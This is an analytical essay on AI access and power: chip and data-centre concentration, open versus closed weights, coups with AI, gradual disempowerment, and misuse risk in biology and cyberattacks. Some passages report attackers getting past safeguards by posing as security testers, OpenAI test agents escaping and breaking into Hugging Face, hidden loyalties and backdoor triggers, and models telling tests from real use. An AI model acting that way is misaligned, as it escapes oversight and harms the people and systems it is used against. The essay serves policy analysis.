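People already use more AI for better-paid work. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the typical wage for the task and found that conversations in the highest group used about twice as many tokens as those in the lowest. It also found that users of the consumer version of Claude chose Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks but 12% of tutors' tasks. Part of the difference in tokens arises because building an app takes more text than explaining a concept. There are also exceptions. Pharmacists are well paid, but their typical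 tasks used very few tokens. The twofold difference in tokens is also much smaller than the difference between a tenant's budget and a property company's.

Falling prices can even widen that gap. Suppose a tenant and a property company each buy $10 of AI tokens a month at the same price, which then falls by 90%. The tenant asks the same questions and now pays $1. The company finds new uses for AI, buys 30 times as many tokens as before and pays $30. Both are better off, but the company now uses 30 times as much AI as the tenant.

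How much the company gains by spending more than the tenant depends on the task. A letter asking for a deposit back won't improve much after the second draft, so the tenant's $1 may buy a letter as good as the company could get. But running more agents can keep improving the company's search through 50,000 old emails for evidence against her, or its estimate of the highest rent each of its tenants would pay before moving out.

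## Who holds power when everyone can use AI?

The tenant and the property company can afford different amounts of AI, but both get it from somebody else. A factory makes the chips, a data-centre owner installs them, a developer trains a model on them, a distributor supplies the model, and an application presents it to the user. Whoever controls one of these layers has power over users who cannot go elsewhere. Published weights give users an alternative only for the model itself, and critics of open AI models doubt that this achieves much while the other layers stay as they are.

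### From the chip factory to the app

An accountancy office that moves from a closed AI service to Kimi K3 on another company's servers no longer depends on the closed developer, but its new host needs the same sort of chips as the old one, and few companies make them. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. All three companies have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC held 73% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung, in second place, held 7%, according to Design & Reuse's *Q2 Foundry Market Grows 29%* (2026). That market includes chips for phones and cars, so these shares are only a rough guide to AI chips.

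China is building its own chip supply chain. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% as the government pushes data centres to buy domestic chips, though these are still five to ten years behind, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips could free the office's host from Nvidia and TSMC, but it would then depend on suppliers that Beijing supports and can direct.

Ownership of the data centres is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter. The estimate misses some owners, but the five companies' share clearly rose while open-weight models were catching up. If the office leaves a host that overcharges, its next host may still be one of these five, or rent machines from them.

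Almost no one has enough computing power to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
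| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so even they can lose access to it. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of SpaceXAI's data centres and part of another, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's competition regulator counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to the AI industry. The regulator worried that firms controlling scarce inputs might withhold them from competitors.

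The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which left plenty for running open models, but their share could grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, so they use about 80% of it within five years. Epoch calls the example naive, and growth on that scale would need an enormous increase in spending. During such growth, though, companies that host open models would have to bid against much richer customers for the same machines.

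Published weights don't give outsiders the means to train the next model, and they don't change who owns the applications. OpenAI serves around a billion people and decides which models ChatGPT offers. A start-up can build a rival on K3 without permission, but it still has to persuade people to leave a familiar app that may hold years of their conversations.

### The case that open AI is still concentrated

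David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

Widder, Whittaker and West argue that open-source software threatened big companies because a programmer with an ordinary computer could take an operating system's code, rebuild it and offer a rival version. An AI model also requires data, people to label and grade that data, software tools and a great deal of computing power. Outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on a published model, but publication doesn't give them the other resources they would need to compete with its developer. They conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, even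 when a developer publishes everything it can.

They also argue that openness can strengthen the company that practises it. Meta created PyTorch, free software that researchers everywhere use to build models. Because outsiders build with PyTorch, Meta can easily adopt their inventions and hire people who already know its systems. A company can also gain from publishing a model, since thousands of strangers will find its faults and improve it for free.

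Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that open projects work well when their products are cheap to run and distribute, which the largest models are not. This supports the criticism when it comes to building models, but the criticism applies less well to the accountancy office, which doesn't want to train a model and benefits a good deal from being able to change hosts. Lee and colleagues also cite research describing the users of open models as nomadic, because they move to each new model that beats the last. Those users are mostly enthusiasts, but a developer whose customers behave like that has little "power over" them.

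### Why the frontier might have few companies

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain the concentration through costs. A foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, is very expensive to train and cheap to run. If training costs *F*, and each unit of output costs *c* to produce, the average cost of *q* units is:

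average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Vipra and Korinek think the market for frontier AI models tends towards a natural monopoly, an industry in which one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run, a company that sells a billion blocks of a million tokens has an average cost of $2 per block. A newcomer with the same costs and an equally good model, but a tenth of the sales, has an average cost of $11. The larger company can make a profit by charging $3, but the newcomer would lose money at that price.

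Other factors also favour concentration. One developer can make several specialised models more cheaply than several developers could, early entrants have a head start, and skilled staff, data and chips are scarce. A leading developer can also extend its power into neighbouring markets, for instance by favouring its own legal assistant over those of law firms that depend on its model. Vipra and Korinek therefore called for competition authorities to monitor developers' links to neighbouring markets, and for regulators to hold the leading developers to standards of price, quality and equal access, much as they do with electricity companies. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier, where training costs are lower and open models are available.

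Since then, more strong competitors have reached the frontier than the cost argument would imply. In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear market leader. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. A head start is worth less in AI than in electricity because a model is out of date within a year or so, and every developer then has to pay for training again. A newcomer that can raise the money can enter at the next generation. Vipra and Korinek allowed for either a single producer or a small number of them. The current market fits the milder prediction, with a handful of developers mostly renting computing power from a handful of cloud companies.

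Companies that host an open model don't have to cover *F*, because someone else has already paid it. If they compete the price down towards *c*, the developer is left with little money for its next model. Open releases therefore depend on sponsors with other reasons to fund them. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, announced a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside in August 2026 to support open AI in America, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Sponsors can change their minds, as Meta did when it delayed its largest open model.

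### How far behind are open models?

The lag between open and closed models is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match what the best closed model could already do. Customers who want to avoid closed developers have to accept a model that far behind. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average of about three months, well within the year that Bengio and colleagues allowed. In May 2026 Epoch AI described models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

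These estimates probably understate the gap between open and closed models. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and the gap is wider in some areas, including cyber tasks. The comparison also leaves out closed models that developers have finished but not released.

Being six months behind the best AI models hardly matters to an accountant whose software handles tax returns well enough, but it could matter a great deal when users compete directly. If two companies are searching the same program for flaws, or bidding in the same market, the one with the better model may win nearly every time, and the loser can't undo those losses by getting an equally good model later. So a short lag can protect customers from high prices while still leaving the leading developers and their governments with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

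The Chinese developers are the best evidence that openness makes a difference. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are outside the American group in the table, trained strong models by building partly on published work. Moonshot's earlier K2 model used an architecture very similar to the one DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek's open release helped Moonshot catch up and then publish a rival model, the kind of competition that Widder, Whittaker and West thought openness alone would not bring.

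However, both companies still needed thousands of advanced chips and wealthy backers, and both answer to the Chinese government. Neither Moonshot nor the government can take back K3, but either could keep K4 closed. Chinese competition has given customers a choice between two groups of powerful suppliers, which is better than one, but they still depend on one or the other.

### Nvidia buys the place where people find open models

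On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to Nvidia. Large customers such as Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia, so Fortune (2026) considers open-weight models important to Nvidia's future business. A small company that runs an open model is unlikely to design its own chips, so it will probably need another company's.

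HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had previously called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every chip and cloud company and not to require its own hardware. It could keep that promise and still benefit, for example by making sure new models run on Nvidia's chips on the first day and on other chips a month later. Developers could then end up on Nvidia's hardware just by working as they usually do.

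The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but Nvidia has lost a similar argument before. Its $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after competition authorities objected (The Next Web, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, so different people may have to keep the promises.

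Open weights limit the damage a bad owner could do, because people can move their copies to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. But the owner could still influence which models newcomers find first, which ones run easily and which cloud provider the site suggests. If the purchase goes through, it supports Widder, Whittaker and West on distribution, because a large company will pay more to own the place where people find open models as those models become more successful.

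### The state as gatekeeper

Governments can also cut users off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the order.

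The order didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*), so it switched both models off for everyone. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

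The government acted because a partner company had found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the general public. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to its models, so after helping to trigger the order, it also had to carry it out. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling a model on such grounds would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic is an interested party, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

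In late June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In its letter, the department said the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

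Officials had never used export law this way. It normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology, but the department applied it to people who were only using a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request, without an order, though it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

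European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch". An accountant in Lyon who ran K3 on a French company's servers would not have noticed the order. This is probably the clearest case of open weights protecting people from concentrated power. The protection depends on the weights already being public, and a government can stop a company in its own country from publishing them. It can also pressure hosts or restrict chip sales.

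Some people want governments to have this power. Anthropic argued in the same statement that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law. But an authority that can recall a dangerous model within hours can also withdraw a model from a country it is in a dispute with. Courts and clear legal tests can make the second use harder. If a model's weights are public, the authority can't recall it for either purpose.

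### Why rulers have needed other people

Even people with little money or authority have had some power over their rulers, because rulers need them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and ordered an elite unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can stall an illegal order or leak it. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy.

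If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a ruler or an owner could do without their consent. Three works published in 2025 develop this argument. All three concern AI much more capable than any that existed at the time, so they are more useful for identifying what to watch for than for predicting when it will happen.

### Coups with few accomplices

A coup would be the fastest way to lose this check, and *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could deploy military robots and administrative systems that obey him personally, so that no officer could refuse his orders. A developer's leaders, or a spy among its staff, could train a model with a hidden loyalty that remains after the army or the civil service adopts the model.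 Or a few people with sole use of a very capable model could set thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and its own research and development. A few thousand employees therefore had roughly as much computing power as around a billion users. If a future model could plan and carry out long projects by itself, whoever directed the computing power reserved for internal use would command an AI workforce that nobody else could match.

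Wide access would help most against a group trying to seize power with advanced AI that only it can use. If courts, legislatures, journalists and rival companies had equally good models, the group's AI would face capable opponents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing such capabilities with several independent groups rather than publishing them, because some of the same capabilities would help others seize power. Howard also warns of a power gap between those who have advanced AI and those who don't, but he would close it by giving people the model weights.

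Public access to AI does little to protect against military robots that obey one person. A citizen with an excellent chatbot still can't command or stop a tank. One proposal is to require military AI to obey the law and to have several people approve any changes to it. Access helps somewhat against hidden loyalties, because outsiders can examine published weights for as long as they like. But researchers have shown that a developer can build a trigger into a model that ordinary testing doesn't find. A well-hidden loyalty might therefore survive in a public model, and users would then spread it.

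One objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly, and that officers would notice if they were losing control of their weapons and have a strong motive to resist. This makes a sudden coup through the military less likely in a country with independent courts and a professional army. The objection is weaker for countries where the ruler already appoints loyal commanders and can choose who supplies the robots.

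### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, spending and attention. A company that ignores its staff, for example, loses them. As AI replaces people in more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and those that still do may lose to competitors that don't.

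Suppose a manager lets an AI system set her shop's prices because the shop next door does. Later she lets it choose suppliers and negotiate the rent, and after some years she is approving decisions she no longer understands. She could take back control at any time, but her costs would rise and her customers would leave. Kulveit and his co-authors expect something similar to happen in governments and culture. They also expect these losses of control to reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits persuading governments that no longer depend on taxpayers.

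Wide access doesn't stop this process and may speed it up. Because every manager can get the pricing system, none can safely refuse it. Publishing the weights could even remove a check on the process, because no single company could then limit what the systems do. The paper does suggest a use for AI that represents ordinary people faithfully, for instance by following negotiations too fast and complex for them. But that requires agents that serve their users, and the employees in Anthropic's trading experiment couldn't tell when theirs were doing a poor job.

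Critics reply that if AI systems do what their owners want, humans remain in charge, and owners can change course when they dislike the results. They add that people would keep their votes and property. This objection is strongest for one owner acting alone. It is weaker when each owner fears losing to the others, because they may all dislike the results and still have no safe way to stop. Governments have sometimes solved such problems with common rules, as they did with child labour, so the outcome isn't inevitable. But many of those rules were adopted under pressure from voters who could also withhold their labour.

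### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus more on whether governments and companies will have reason to invest in people. *The Intelligence Curse* is named after the resource curse, in which some countries with oil or diamonds tend to have poor and badly treated populations. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil needs a port, some engineers and an army, but not many educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies whose income comes from AI's output will have as little reason to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners and then to replace their staff, starting with the most junior.

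Employment has fallen among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI. One would expect to see this early in a shift to a society that doesn't need workers, but the fall has other possible explanations, and the country is very far from not needing workers.

Of the three works, this one gives wide access the largest role. Drago and Laine want technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. They also want AI that individuals own and that makes them more productive, and stronger democratic institutions before the economic pressure arrives. They reason that people who use AI to produce things others will pay for remain worth investing in. They have since founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build private, personal AI, so they now have a financial interest in this remedy.

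The analogy with oil is open to dispute. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put the revenue into a public fund instead of neglecting its citizens. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Others have criticised their methods, but if Haber and Menaldo are right, a country's institutions matter more than its source of income. That would weaken the prediction that AI wealth will corrupt institutions and strengthen the case for acting on them early.

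Personal AI keeps its owner's work valuable only while she and the model together do better than the model alone. If a company can get the same results by running the model without her, it has no reason to pay her to use it. Her income would then depend on how much computing power she owns. Divided equally, the world's AI chips would come to the equivalent of about one H100 for every 400 people, while Google alone has about five million.

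## How much large-scale harm could open access enable?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted several independent groups, rather than everyone, to have the most powerful AI capabilities, because some people would use them to attack others. How much such misuse matters depends on the harm. A dishonest landlord with a chatbot can cheat his own tenants, and a court can deal with him afterwards. But even if nearly all users are harmless, one person or a small group might hurt thousands or millions of people by releasing an engineered virus or shutting down the computers of a country's hospitals.

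### One attacker among many

Suppose *N* people are capable of such an attack, and each has the same probability *p* of attempting one in a given year. Each of them refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them refrain is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of *p*.

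| People capable of an attack | Chance of an attempt each year if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if *p* is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

If *N* people are capable of causing large-scale harm and each has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is roughly *N* times *p*, as long as that chance is small. So ten times as many capable people means ten times the risk, which is the core of the case against giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends equally on *p*, and estimates of *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. We can conclude that wider access raises the risk, but not whether the risk is large.

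The risk also depends on how often attempts succeed. Suppose a thousand people are capable of an attack, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting one in a given year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The chance of a successful attack would then be about 1% each year, or about 10% over a decade. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 did kill people. AI could increase the danger by making more people capable of an attack and by raising the success rate of those who would have tried anyway.

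The calculation makes two other doubtful assumptions. One is that people decide independently. If all thousand belonged to one organisation and obeyed its leader, the chance of an attempt would be 0.1% instead of 63%. Real attackers fall somewhere in between, because some copy each other. The other assumption is that everyone has the same *p*. The people who can make biological weapons today are mostly scientists with careers to lose, though the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. People who become capable only with AI's help could have a higher *p*, because they would not have spent years training alongside colleagues who might have noticed something wrong.

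### What changes when the weights are public

Closed models can also help attackers, so the case against open weights has to rest on what the developer of a closed model can do to prevent this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors. More people can use these models, change them and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw them. These properties create both the benefits and the dangers of open weights. For example, both a defence lawyer protecting a client and a criminal can keep their use of the model private.

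The developers of open models accept much of this. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which states that developers cannot detect patterns of abuse after release or trace a particular misuse to its source. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, so one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on harmless data.

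Readers can use the table to estimate how much keeping a model closed reduces the chance of an attempted attack. Suppose a thousand people could carry out an attack with a model's unrestricted help, and each has a *p* of 1 in 1,000. If a closed developer's safeguards and monitoring stopped 95% of them from getting that help, 50 would remain, and the yearly chance of an attempt would fall from 63% to about 5%. If the safeguards were easy to get round and stopped only 20%, the chance would fall to just 55%.

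The size of the best models is a partial barrier to misuse. Because few people can run or retrain the largest ones, Tse and colleagues expect the added danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. That would keep *N* small for a while. Size offers less protection where attackers can rent the hardware, and as smaller models become as good as today's large ones.

Even when releasing a model openly looks beneficial on average, waiting can be better, because the developer can still publish it later but can't take it back once it is public. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 million a month in benefits for two years, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous enough to cause $2 billion of damage. Publishing it now has an expected value of $240 million minus $200 million, or $40 million. If six months of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous, the developer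 could wait, lose $60 million of benefits and publish only if it proved safe. The expected value would then be 90% of $180 million, or $162 million. Even if the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would have an expected value of $71 million.

However, waiting prevents hardly any of the damage if a competitor publishes an equally capable model next month. The tests may also reveal very little. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

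### Harm compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors proposed the most widely used way to judge these dangers in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a study should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. It is not enough to show that an open model can explain something dangerous if a library book explains it equally well. Their test has six steps:

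- say exactly who might do what harm, and how;
- estimate how much of that harm happens without open models;
- list the defences that already exist;
- look for evidence that open models add to the harm;
- consider how easily defences could adapt;
- state the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Criminals sent fraudulent emails by the million before language models existed, and spam filters and bank checks stop many of them however well they are written. A model that only improves the grammar may therefore add little risk. But the added risk could be large if the model can also hold a convincing conversation with each of a million victims, because existing defences were not built for that.

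The group reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk, because much of it skipped some of these steps. They considered the danger clearer for sexual images of people who had not consented, which open image models had made much easier to produce. That harm is already widespread, so researchers can count victims rather than estimate the chance of a first attack. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove the markers that identify an image or text as AI-made.

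In August 2025 OpenAI applied a similar test to its open-weight models, gpt-oss, before releasing them. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models, according to Zhang. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities people could already get from open models, and released the models.

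That decision also shows a weakness of the test. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% together raise it to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date would avoid this problem, but developers would have to agree on the date, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish. The result can also depend on which models are used for comparison. The gpt-oss models added little compared with other open models, but might have added more compared with closed models whose safeguards were working.

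### What the biology trial found

The best direct evidence about biology is a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It measured uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with an AI model than without it. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus, some using only the internet and others also using language models.

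The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the whole workflow. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

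The result counts against the claim that models of that period could enable an ordinary person to make a weapon. Almost no participants finished, with or without AI, even though they all had a laboratory and far more support than a criminal could expect. The result resembles that of the Oxford medical trial, in which people got much less out of the chatbots than the models' own scores suggested. The same difficulty in using chatbots would also protect the public from clumsy attackers.

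However, the trial can't rule out a worrying effect. About nine people completed the workflow, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Small improvements on individual tasks can also compound. If success on each of five independent tasks became 1.4 times as likely, success on all five would become about five times as likely. The completion figures show no sign of such an increase, but they are too uncertain to exclude one.

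The trial also measured the average novice, but the danger comes from the most capable and persistent people who mean harm. A model that greatly helps one user in a thousand would hardly change the results of a trial with 153 participants. A determined group could also work for years instead of one summer. The models tested are now more than a year old. Chatbots that ask their users questions have improved medical conversations, and similar progress could help novices in a laboratory.

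Developers have been more cautious about newer models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible under its existing approach to testing.

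These findings are compatible with the trial. A company's inability to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger exists, and the trial could have missed a real effect. The findings and the trial also concern different people, since a state programme already has scientists and laboratories. The evidence so far is a reason for caution with the next models, but it doesn't support the claim that open models have already put biological weapons within everyone's reach. A larger trial with current models, including some participants with basic laboratory training, would be more informative than another written test.

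### Open and closed models in cyberattacks

A cyberattacker doesn't need a laboratory, and an AI agent can do much of the work, so the gap between the information a model provides and what its user achieves is smaller. The lag between open and closed models therefore matters more. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the general lag at four to eight months. Kimi K3 was far behind the American models on cyber tasks in the British test in July 2026. But by mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with them. These reports concern different models, and they suggest that the average lag doesn't reliably predict how long a particular dangerous ability will remain exclusive to closed models.

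Closed models have been misused too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same product against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The attackers got round the safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report, explains that defensive work often looks much like an attack, which makes such tricks hard to prevent.

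OpenAI had set around 1,200 agents a test of hacking skills, and those that escaped broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve it, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. No malicious user was involved. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Rules on publishing weights would have made no difference, because the models were closed and one was an unreleased prototype.

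Closed access did not prevent misuse in these cases, but they aren't evidence that open models are equally safe. Anthropic knew about the attackers because they were using its servers, and it could ban their accounts, share what it had learned and improve its detection. If they had run an open model on their own machines, nobody would have received the same warning, so public records almost certainly undercount misuse of open models.

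When Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July, it also did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open model without any, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the attack in their own systems over the following weekend. Central records made it possible to identify the source, but OpenAI looked only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

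### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The potential harm depends not only on the number of possible attackers but also on how much the same models help their targets. Whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more is called the offence-defence balance. The companies that signed the July open letter argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They also argued, in the full text reproduced in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), that relying on a few closed models creates a few points where failure would affect everyone. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot adapt AI and run it on their own machines are constrained when speed matters most.

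Hugging Face became the main example. After its language-model-based monitoring system detected the intrusion, the company wanted AI agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting real attack commands, which Anthropic's safeguards blocked in both Fable and Opus, Forlini reports. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It finished the work in hours rather than the usual days, and kept the stolen passwords and other attack data in-house.

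The example supports a narrower claim than many headlines made. Jernite credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack, but ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used it to investigate afterwards. ChinaTalk cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who found no evidence in the later reports that open models provided significant defence in real time. Hugging Face's disclosure calls the work forensic analysis. Jernite may still be partly right, because the analysis traced which passwords the agents had touched, and the company had to replace those to keep intruders out.

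Some advocates concluded that American developers should drop their restrictions. David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). That follows only if attackers can do equally well with the Chinese models, which depends on how close Chinese and American models are in capability at the time. Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It recommended that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and suggests testing any commercial model on real attack data in advance.

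CNA reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users after the attack. Such programmes help a well-known company more than a small hospital that has never dealt with an AI developer and discovers an intrusion outside working hours. The hospital can use an open model without anyone's permission if it has suitable machines and someone who can use them.

Hugging Face also needed only an already public model to investigate the attack, while the attacking agents used some of the most advanced models in existence. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit from open models some way behind the frontier, at least when investigating an attack. The letter's claim that defenders need comparable capabilities is stronger for other tasks, such as finding flaws before the attacker does.

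### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

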